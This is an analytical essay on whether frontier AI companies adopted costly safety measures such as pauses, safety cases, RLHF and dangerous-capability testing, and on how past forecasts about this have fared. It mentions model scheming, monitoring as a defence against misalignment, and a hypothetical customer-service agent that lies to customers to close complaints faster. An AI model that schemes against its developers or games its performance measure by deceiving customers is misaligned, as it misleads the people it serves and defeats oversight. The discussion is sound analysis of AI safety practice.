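Most of the methods companies have adopted take some effort but don't cause delays. Safety researchers have also expected companies to take costly measures, meaning ones that delay a model, limit its use, or take up a large share of the company's staff or computing power. The most demanding of these was to stop building more capable models until the company could show they were safe.

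To show that, the company would need a high-assurance safety case. This is an argument that a system is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe given how the company will use it, written so that outsiders can audit the reasoning. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt predicted that frontier companies probably wouldn't produce one in time, and that they would carry on without it.

### What Greenblatt predicted

His forecast is about AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every task a person could do remotely. He gave companies less than a 20% chance of succeeding at high-assurance safety cases if they build and use such AI within four years. To succeed, a company would have to show that all its systems together, over its whole lifetime, carry less than a 0.25% risk of existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably permanent).

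The 0.25% is Greenblatt's guess at the point where, under typical moral views, a company facing no outside pressure could proceed without further delay. Delay also leads to deaths if advanced AI could save some of the roughly 0.7% of people who die each year. He had some sympathy for a limit of 1%.

The safety case has to cover theft, because a thief could run the model without the company's safeguards. Greenblatt thought this required at least Security Level 5 on a scale from the think tank RAND, the level at which a company can withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. He didn't expect any company to reach that level within four years, especially not without severely hampering its own work.

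The company would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Greenblatt thought there was about a 15% chance that all the evidence would look good, from the model's design to its behaviour in tests. Even then, he would put the probability of scheming at around 3%. To get from 3% to 0.25%, the company would need a further argument that the risk was about twelve times lower. Restrictions and monitoring might support such an argument, but he saw perhaps a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction would be too burdensome to achieve.

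It is easier for a company to have a safe model than to prove that the model is safe. If there is an 80% chance that a model isn't scheming, the company will probably be fine, but it may have no way to find out whether the model is scheming.

Earlier AI systems could speed up the safety work. Greenblatt estimated that, on optimistic assumptions, they would add the equivalent of six years of research before the expert-level systems arrived. But five of those six years would come from systems powerful enough to need their own safety cases.

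Greenblatt didn't think the lack of a safety case would stop any company. Producing one would take many years, and a company that paused alone for that long would no longer be at the frontier. Its leaders would also have a respectable reason to continue, since a company more careful than its rivals can use its models to reduce the risks those rivals create. Greenblatt mostly agreed with this argument, and in many circumstances he wouldn't have wanted a notably responsible company to pause. He thought companies probably wouldn't pause even if they believed they were imposing a 5% existential risk every year, but he expected that some would if their leaders put the risk above 50%.

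### What we can judge already

Greenblatt's 20% figure applies only if someone builds AI that meets his definition within his four-year period, which ends in 2029. Nobody had done so by December 2026, so the forecast can't be scored yet, and if such AI arrives after 2029, the forecast can never be scored. The same is true of his prediction that no company would refuse to build such AI for lack of a safety case.

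Some of his premises are easier to check, such as his view of security, which still looks right. When Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite of its safety framework, it quoted RAND's judgment that Security Level 5 is "currently not possible".

Greenblatt's remark that few companies had publicly said it might ever be good to slow down is out of date. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But all three positions were conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. None of the three offered to pause first, which is what Greenblatt would have predicted.

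Anthropic came closest to a trial run of such a measure. Its old framework required an "affirmative case" about misalignment risks once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached that threshold, but said it was becoming harder to be confident about this. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, it replaced the framework with one that didn't commit it to producing an affirmative case. Greenblatt's standard is far more demanding than the requirement Anthropic dropped.

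### Who expected a pause?

Greenblatt was arguing against a common impression that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't show the risks were acceptable. He cited an 80,000 Hours interview in which Nick Joseph, the company's head of training, said that in this situation Anthropic should pause and "focus all of our efforts on safety and security work". If that failed, Joseph said, the company should make the case to governments and other companies that the danger was serious and imminent.

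Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's safety framework, the responsible scaling policy (RSP), described a similar arrangement in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Companies would promise to "stop scaling when particular capabilities benchmarks are hit" and resume only once they met safety targets. Governments would then turn the promises into law. Hubinger presented this as one way things could go well, but said he didn't necessarily expect it to happen.

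The company's own documents also gave this impression. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic originally wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

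But Anthropic's policy had an exception, which *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces through successive versions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could do so if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent precautions, which was much more likely because several companies were close together at the frontier.

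Many people seem to have missed the exception, or heard something firmer in conversation. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the framework bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast. Others argued over an earlier report by Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite. The report described commitments to delay AI development "if needed", but also recommended escape clauses. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had promised to pause on its own.

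The commenter's deeper complaint was that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. A forecaster who took the promise at face value in 2023 was predicting both that Anthropic would do what it had promised and that it wouldn't change the promise.

### How the promises changed

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, quotes the safety frameworks of twelve companies as they stood that December. Nine of the companies gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The table compares what four companies promised at different times.

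| Company | Earlier promise | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023–2025: pause training if safeguards fall behind, with an exception for careless rivals | February 2026: delay only if it has a clear lead, or if every leading rival can show its models are safe and Anthropic falls short of them |
| OpenAI | First version: bring risk down to "medium" before deployment | Version 2: halt development at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but leadership may accept remaining risks |
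| Google DeepMind | Earlier versions: pause commitments, by the Future of Life Institute's account | Version 3.0: proceed if the risk is acceptable, for example because security matches that of comparable models |
| Meta | December 2025: stop development if it can't reduce a critical risk | July 2026: weaker, by the institute's account |

In July 2026, the panel grading companies for the Future of Life Institute found that all four companies had weakened or voided earlier promises to pause unilaterally. OpenAI had allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

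Some of these changes came before Anthropic's rewrite. Google DeepMind had tied its security standard to other companies' models by December 2025, two months earlier. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) had already found that some companies' commitments had weakened without a clear explanation. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" about major steps such as pausing development, so even before 2026 outsiders would often have struggled to tell whether a company had broken a commitment.

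Accounts also differ on how much Google DeepMind had originally committed to. The panel thought the company had voided its earlier pause commitments, but Greenblatt had read an early version of its framework as not yet committing it to anything.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its panelists have similar worries. This is a reason for caution about how much damage the changes did, but less so about whether the wording changed. The documents are public, and Williams and Freund, who ended up fairly positive about Anthropic's rewrite, also describe it as dropping the pause commitment.

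### When would Anthropic still delay?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delaying in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which at the time meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

In one of these, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will follow soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the other, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

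Suppose instead that Anthropic and two competitors are within a few months of each other, and one of the competitors is careless. Anthropic has no clear lead, and its competitors aren't all safe, so neither commitment applies. Greenblatt had a similar situation in mind when he argued that competition would prevent a pause.

Anthropic has since softened the change a little. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. It would be very hard to catch Anthropic breaking this promise, because it could keep the promise by considering a pause and then deciding against it.

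### Why give up the promise?

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. It had found that tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so reaching one did little to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. If Anthropic stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition".

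Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) also describes the pressure that the old promise created inside Anthropic. Staff knew that if they declared a model over one of the higher thresholds, the framework would require the company to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure. Under the new framework, Anthropic regularly publishes reports on how much risk it thinks there is, whatever the level, and no longer has to argue that it has met a standard.

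A promise to stop when a test comes out badly gives a company a reason to avoid bad results. But Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's promise also led to stronger protections against jailbreaks that help people make chemical or biological weapons, which needed work from many teams with other priorities. He concluded that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The goals for later models were so hard to reach that staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make small improvements and hope the deadline was distant.

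Karnofsky also predicted that no frontier company will pause or significantly slow development on its own because of this sort of policy. He dismissed the idea that companies are all waiting for somebody to go first, because he believed some of those not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. Karnofsky works for Anthropic, and one critic in the discussion pointed to the money that he (through his wife) and the chief executive stood to make from the company. This financial interest is a reason to be wary when he says a pause would do little good, but it doesn't make his prediction less credible, since people running a company are well placed to know what it won't do.

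Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would pause even before the rewrite. They disliked the rewrite at first, but came to think it was better to be honest about such limits than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worried that Anthropic was more likely to deploy dangerous models without the promise, because breaking it would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulators.

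### Shah's case against firm commitments

Rohin Shah had argued against firm commitments before Anthropic's rewrite, for a different reason. He told Wiblin in December 2025 that the best action keeps changing as research changes, so it isn't a good idea to commit firmly in advance. His example was the advice on adding alignment research to training data, which reversed within two or three years. A company that had promised to follow the original advice would now be stuck with it.

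This is a good argument against promising to use a particular method. It is a weaker argument against promising a result, such as keeping risk below some level, because the company can then change its methods as research advances. Anthropic's old promise was mostly about results, and the company gave it up because it doubted it could achieve them, not because it had found a better method.

Shah would rather see effort go into expert oversight of companies, but he isn't against holding models back. Google DeepMind tests for present-day harms, such as inciting violence, before every launch, and he said it won't launch a model if the results are bad enough. Delaying a launch is a much smaller sacrifice than halting development, since the company can retrain the model and try again.

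### A model held back

Anthropic's restriction of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 looks much more like a costly measure. Because the model was much better at hacking than earlier models, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser. It also wrote working attacks without human guidance, with the cheapest runs costing under $50.

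*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), an outside review by Epoch AI, found that Mythos's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic kept its best model from most customers for about two months, though no law required it to. That counts against anyone who thought companies would never accept a delay for safety. It counts much less against Greenblatt, who expected short delays and doubted only that a company would stop for years. Anthropic limited who could use the model but continued developing new ones. The danger was also unusually easy to see, because the model could break into software that companies and governments were already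 using.

Anthropic's written promises would have been a poor guide to this decision. When it rewrote its framework in February, it removed the references to cyber operations, which it had listed as a capability under assessment. Two months later, it restricted its best model because of the danger posed by the model's cyber capabilities. Shah could fairly cite this as a case where a company needed to do something its commitments didn't cover.

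Citing national security, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release. Lawfare reported that Anthropic's models were available again on 1 July. Anyone forecasting whether a company will "pause" should therefore specify whether a suspension ordered by a government counts.

### A limit for everyone

On 30 November 2026, The Next Web reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

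This amounts to requiring something like a safety case from every company at once. Greenblatt had thought strong coordination between companies could be very useful but was unlikely, partly because almost none of them showed much public interest. Two leaders of a frontier company have now asked for it, which is evidence against that premise. Their request isn't yet evidence that companies will accept a limit, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to stopping alone.

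In its July report, the Future of Life Institute had criticized the companies' earlier calls for a pause because they didn't define what would trigger one. Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A score of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower scores are better.

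Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also argued that a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could then stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

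## Would companies have adopted these methods without the safety community?

By the end of 2025 nearly all the frontier companies had used AI models to grade AI output, much as Shlegeris forecast in 2022. But he forecast that engineers would do this by default, and adoption alone is weak evidence of that because the safety community was active the whole time. Its members invented some of the methods, helped found some of the companies, and work on the companies' safety teams.

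If nearly every company uses a method, that is only weak evidence that they would have adopted it without the safety community. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that companies would adopt a method on their own and a 50% chance that they would adopt it only because of the safety community. The chance that nearly all of them use it might be 95% in the first case and still 80% in the second, because the safety community exists and has been promoting the method. Seeing nearly every company use it then raises the forecaster's probability that they would have adopted it on their own from 50% to only 54% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80)).

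### Where training on human feedback came from

The best-documented case is RLHF, which trains a model on people's ratings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) used it to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind and included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

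A person watched two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second network, the reward predictor, learned to score clips in a way that matched people's choices. If two clips scored a and b, the predicted probability that a person would prefer the first was e^a / (e^a + e^b), so scores of 2 and 1 meant a 73% chance. The robot then practised getting high scores from the predictor. With about an hour of human time, one robot learned to do a backflip, which is very hard to define in a formula.

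The paper gives a practical motive and a safety motive. The practical motive is that reinforcement learning was of little use for tasks like scrambling an egg, because nobody can easily write a formula that scores how well they are done. The safety motive is that a badly chosen formula could lead a system to pursue something its designers didn't want. A company with no interest in catastrophic risk would still have had the practical motive.

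The basic idea was also older than the safety community's interest in it. In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of academic work on learning from human ratings, and say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two earlier papers. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method back to TAMER, a system that learned from people's scores of an agent's actions. The 2017 team scaled the approach up from robots with four degrees of freedom (ways of moving), in the earlier work they built on most directly, to robots with dozens.

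### Would somebody else have done it?

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano wrote that he had expected simple human feedback to run into trouble eventually, because people can't always judge the consequences of what a model does. He was more interested in possible remedies, such as iterated amplification and adversarial training. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to didn't care about the remedies, because they thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical. He helped build the simple version partly to get people working on better ones. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017, also wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it, in his case with debate. He started the larger team that applied RLHF to language models.

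By 2023 some people in the safety community thought that developing RLHF had been a mistake, because it made AI more profitable and so might speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. Part of Christiano's defence was that "RLHF was definitely going to be done sooner or later". His team had done it before it mattered much commercially, and he thought others would have done it once it did. He believed that John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a reinforcement-learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway. Christiano thought that if companies had ended up not using RLHF, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well.

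Christiano thinks companies would have used RLHF anyway, but that the safety community made them start sooner so that researchers could move on to the next problem. He conceded that the head start was worth less than he had hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. Researchers could therefore have worked on something else until larger models were available.

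Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He said that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, a gap he put at a year and a half (it was closer to two and a half), no other company focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF work except Anthropic, which had many of the same people. He didn't think Schulman was a good example either, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if Christiano had argued forcefully that it was speeding up commercialization. Christiano doubted this, since he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka said better evidence would be RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano's involvement hadn't influenced.

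Habryka also remembered that, before ChatGPT, people defended their RLHF work by saying it probably wouldn't happen without them. Christiano replied that he had never thought that. But anyone who calls the work essential when seeking support and inevitable when criticized for it is wrong about at least one of those claims.

Habryka later brought up Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. Based on another commenter's guesses, he believed Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and he thought it behaved too badly to be a viable product. One reply blamed the behaviour on poor training by Microsoft, which Habryka found plausible, though he was somewhat sceptical. If Habryka was right, RLHF was more important to ChatGPT's success than Christiano had allowed. But that would also strengthen Christiano's claim that others would have developed RLHF,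 because a company that can't sell a chatbot without it has a strong reason to develop it.

*What just happened?*, a critical history by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, agrees with Habryka. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had thought RLHF wouldn't work because it "seemed too easy", but later said that a real chatbot needed it. So safety researchers introduced RLHF to language models at all three leading companies. If OpenAI's researchers hadn't done the work, the main people who might have were other safety researchers, many of whom were also telling themselves that somebody else would do it.

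This is a good reason to distrust the excuse when safety researchers use it about each other, but it is weaker evidence about what would have happened if none of them had existed. Hassabis's doubts suggest that DeepMind would have been slower to try RLHF, but a company that has already built a large language model can try it fairly cheaply. A delay of a few years seems more plausible than nobody ever trying it.

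### Monitoring at Google DeepMind

When Wiblin asked Shah which external work had been most useful to Google DeepMind, Shah named Redwood Research's. He said the company was "always planning to monitor" its AI systems, but Redwood contributed a way to evaluate how well monitoring works, which influenced how he thinks about choosing between different arrangements. He expects the company to use arguments of this kind, in the medium term, to make the case that Gemini is safe to use internally as far as misalignment is concerned.

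If Shah is right, a researcher who had spent years persuading DeepMind to monitor its models would have wasted the time, but one who worked out how to tell good monitoring from bad would not. That fits Shlegeris's advice to leave the obvious part to the companies and work on what they would otherwise do badly. (Shlegeris runs Redwood, so he had followed it himself.)

Shah's "always" is about what DeepMind would have done without Redwood, though. To show that DeepMind would have adopted these methods without the safety community, he would have to rule out the influence of the community's staff as well as its research, and without people like him the company might have had different plans. Wiblin introduces Shah in *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, a transcript of the same interview, as one of the most influential people to come out of the AI safety world. DeepMind had an AGI safety team well before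 Shah joined, and according to *What just happened?*, Legg was giving talks about the dangers of AGI before he co-founded the company. Shah also thinks company safety teams are probably the biggest influence on what companies actually do, at a technical level, to make AI safe.

### A world without the safety movement

One online essay describes a history without any of this, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky never talks to Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman or the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese laboratories develop language models several years later and treat them as ordinary business software. They see little reason to train on human preferences, because collecting preference data is expensive and the compliance department can add a list of banned words instead.

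Then a telecom company's customer-service agent, judged on how fast it closes complaints, learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found no fault. The company apologizes, and software vendors respond to such incidents by selling dashboards. By 2026 a few laboratories are paying for research on getting a model's objectives right, because misbehaving models cost them money. Vendors advertise "variance control" and avoid the word "safety". Safety looks urgent by 2028, but by then companies have added most of their controls after the fact, and AI agents already run much of the economy.

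The essayist says plainly that this is a story, not evidence. Even so, it is partly compatible with Shlegeris's view, because the companies in it do adopt simple methods for commercial reasons, though late and without thinking about more powerful systems. If companies adopted the methods unprompted but too late, a forecast with no deadline could prove correct while people were still left in serious danger.

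A commenter thought that without the safety community, the world would have looked much more like ours by 2025, perhaps six months to a year behind, with different people in charge and less work on alignment. Philosophy courses already covered thinking machines, films already showed robot takeovers, and many technical people wanted to build AI. The essayist replied that founders matter a great deal, and that companies that started out worried about safety behave very differently from those that didn't. A technology can also stall when nobody is excited about it, as solar power did for a couple of decades. Another commenter wondered whether companion chatbots that drove users to suicide might have forced companies to act, but decided this was unlikely because so little had been done about Meta's chatbots in the real world.

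The essayist and the first commenter at least agree that there would have been less alignment research without the safety community. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, thinks people in that community overestimate their share of the research. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, Shlegeris had assumed that if dangerous AI arrived suddenly, people motivated by existential risk would have done most of the research on alignment. Krueger strongly disagreed, replying that by most reasonable definitions other people were already doing most of it.

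Krueger suspected that the dispute was partly about definitions. Some people count only methods that are likely to work on superintelligent systems. Krueger answered that it isn't obvious which methods those are, and that the safety community had been far too dismissive of approaches that look like hacks. Counting only research done to prevent a catastrophe basically makes the claim true by definition. Krueger takes the danger seriously himself, and initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

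Another commenter asked Krueger for examples. The academic work behind RLHF is a good one, because researchers were training agents on human judgments years before the 2017 paper. But their methods were limited to fairly simple tasks until a team with safety motives scaled them up. Krueger can be right about who does most of the research even if the safety community has a large effect on which of it companies use.

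### Companies with few ties to the safety community

One way to estimate the safety community's influence is to compare companies that have close ties to it with companies that have few. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have had safety researchers among their founders or early staff. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral have few such ties, though Mistral's chief executive used to work at DeepMind.

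The comparison between companies with and without close ties to the safety community is most useful if it covers one method that helps sell a product and one that doesn't. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a chatbot more pleasant to use. Testing a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, costs money and may produce results the company doesn't want. If companies adopt profitable methods on their own and other methods because of the safety community, we would expect both groups to use RLHF but only the companies with close ties to do much dangerous-capability testing.

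The prediction holds for RLHF. Alibaba's September 2023 report on its Qwen models describes RLHF. In January 2024, DeepSeek and Mistral published reports describing a closely related method, which trains a model directly on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. All three companies are the kind of independent team that Habryka had asked for a year earlier.

The best available measure of dangerous-capability testing is the Future of Life Institute's risk assessment grade, which also covers testing by outsiders. The table shows it next to the grade for current harms, which depends partly on safety benchmarks. The sorting of companies by their ties to the safety community is rough, and it leaves out xAI, which is hard to classify because Elon Musk also co-founded OpenAI.

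| Company | Ties | Answered the survey | Current harms | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Close | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Close | Yes | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Close | Yes | C | C+ |
| Meta | Few | Yes | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Few | Yes | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Few | No | C- | F |
| DeepSeek | Few | No | D- | F |
| Mistral | Few | No | F | F |

On risk assessment, every company with close ties to the safety community did better than every company without them. Alibaba and Z.ai came close to OpenAI and Google DeepMind on current harms but failed risk assessment. We should expect roughly this pattern if the safety community mainly affects when companies adopt profitable methods and whether they adopt unprofitable ones at all, but there are several other possible explanations.

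The biggest problem for the RLHF half of the comparison is that Alibaba could copy the method. Suppose Alibaba would be 95% likely to use RLHF if companies adopt such methods on their own, and 30% likely if they adopt them only when they have their own safety researchers. Seeing Alibaba use it would then raise a forecaster's belief in unprompted adoption from 50% to 76%. But by September 2023 OpenAI had published the method and ChatGPT had shown that it worked. If the chance to copy raises the 30% to 80%, the same evidence raises the forecaster's belief only to 54%. Alibaba's use of RLHF is therefore good evidence that a company with few safety researchers will adopt a profitable method once it exists, but poor evidence that such a company would have developed the method itself.

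Disclosure mostly affects the other half. Anyone can run a safety benchmark on Alibaba's models, but outsiders can't tell if Alibaba has privately tested whether they help with weapons. Alibaba's C- and F may partly reflect what graders could see. Z.ai is a useful check on this because it answered the institute's survey and still got an F.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral also publish the weights of many of their models. A company can't monitor what other people do with a model on their own computers, so comparing the groups on monitoring would be unfair. Dangerous-capability testing is a better basis for comparison. A company can do it before publishing a model's weights, and has more reason to because it can't take the weights back.

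Size may matter too. DeepSeek and Mistral are small next to Google, and a small company may have nobody to spare for tests that customers don't ask for. Meta, which is huge, got the best risk assessment grade of the companies with few ties. But size can't be the only explanation, because Alibaba is far bigger than Anthropic. A company with less capable models also has less reason to look for dangerous abilities, just as Google DeepMind saw little reason to defend against jailbreaks until its models were capable enough to be misused.

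### Legal pressure

Laws make it even harder to tell what the safety community has changed. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models on the European market to test them and reduce serious risks. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some changes that seem to reflect the influence of safety staff may therefore be efforts to comply with the law.

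Mistral's result is hard to explain by the law alone, because the company is French and subject to the Act but came last in the index. However, the European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began only in August 2026, after the institute had collected its evidence. The institute attributes the ratings of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai largely to Chinese regulation, so Alibaba's C- may be due more to the government than to customers.

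US measures in 2026 could widen the gap in testing between companies with close ties to the safety community and other companies, unlike a European law that applies to everyone, which would tend to narrow it. According to Lawfare, an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework giving the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department also forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, and the institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. A company that expects government testers to examine its model has a strong reason to look for dangerous abilities first. All three companies with close ties are American or American-owned, so the gap could grow from mid-2026 even if their safety staff had no influence.

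This can't explain the grades in the table, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the suspension. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had also found a clear divide between the same three companies and the rest, and risk assessment was one of the areas where the divide was widest.

The laws are not entirely separate from the safety community either. Safety organisations, including the Future of Life Institute, campaigned for the AI Act to cover general-purpose models. Without these organisations, the Act might have been weaker, which would have given Mistral even less reason to test.

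## How well have the recorded forecasts done?

Scoring a forecast requires a probability, a deadline and a resolution criterion, and the best-known predictions about company behaviour lack at least one of these. Shah (2019) and Shlegeris (2022) put no probability on what companies would do. Greenblatt (2025) did, but his forecast applies only if somebody builds a kind of AI that does not yet exist. The rest of the record is mostly one researcher's ratings from 2020, some questions on forecasting websites, and a yearly survey.

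### Critch's estimates

In November 2020 Andrew Critch, who works on extinction risk from AI, scored how neglected ten research areas were in 2015 and 2020, and forecast their scores for 2030 (Critch 2020, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*). He wanted to help researchers decide what to work on, and called the scores entirely subjective. Three of the areas are below, with scores out of 10 and higher numbers meaning more neglect.

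| Area | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Preference learning means teaching a system what people want, and RLHF is the main example. Critch expected companies to pursue it because it would help them make products people want to use and advertisements they want to click on. This forecast looks right, since chatbot makers adopted RLHF and much of the company research that Delaney and colleagues counted was about improving human feedback. But it was the easiest of the three forecasts, because the score was already down to 1 in 2020.

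Interpretability is research on making a model's reasoning understandable to people. Critch predicted a large fall in neglect because he thought companies would find it hard to improve products they didn't understand. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was advising Anthropic to treat prevention as seriously as interpretability, which suggests that Anthropic wasn't neglecting interpretability. Other companies seem to have done less. In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still urging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to put more resources into it. A steady decline in neglect from 6 to 2 would have reached 4 by the end of 2025, which seems about right. However, Amodei's main argument for interpretability was that it would improve safety, not that it would help product development. If that is typical, Critch was right about the trend but wrong about the reason, and interpretability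 spread partly because the safety community promoted it.

Accountability research tries to make it easier to hold people and organisations responsible for what their AI systems do. Critch pointed out that drug companies have to accept outside audits of how they handle viruses, while AI companies faced nothing similar. Five years later most companies were still weak here. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) gave five companies between 15% and 48%, and only Anthropic got any credit for having a properly resourced executive risk officer. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage founded an institute that January to press for outside audits of AI companies. Its launch paper had more than 30 co-authors, so people were working on the problem, but companies had yet to make such audits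 routine. (These are signs of what companies do, and Critch was scoring research, so they are only a rough check.)

The three areas are in the order he predicted, but they were in the same order in 2020, so a forecast of no change would also have been right. He also expected all ten areas to become less neglected, which was likely while the whole field was growing. His riskier prediction, which seems to be coming true so far, was that interpretability would get much more attention while accountability mostly wouldn't, widening the gap between them from 1 point to 3.

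Nobody else can settle the matter, though, because Critch scored accountability partly by how far it fell short of where he wanted it to be. Two people could agree on how much work was going on and still give different scores. The scores are also about research, so even a perfect forecast of neglect would cover only the lowest level of adoption.

### Questions on forecasting websites

Forecasting websites avoid some of these problems because they fix the wording and the deadline in advance. The most useful set of questions went up at the end of September 2023 on Metaculus, which combines its users' probabilities into one forecast. Each question covered OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the same terms.

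jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), in *Will the listed AI companies/labs create a board risk committee*, attracted 21 forecasters. jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), in *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, attracted 52. Metaculus' *Will the listed AI companies/labs practice implementing emergency response plans* (2023) is about rehearsing for an emergency. Metaculus' *Will the listed AI companies/labs have merge and assist clauses* (2023) is about promises like the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI and help it instead.

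| By 1 January 2025, did the company... | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| create a board risk committee? | Yes | No | No |
| pause a model after detecting dangerous capabilities? | No | No | No |
| practise an emergency response plan? | No | No | No |
| have a merge-and-assist clause? | Yes | No | No |

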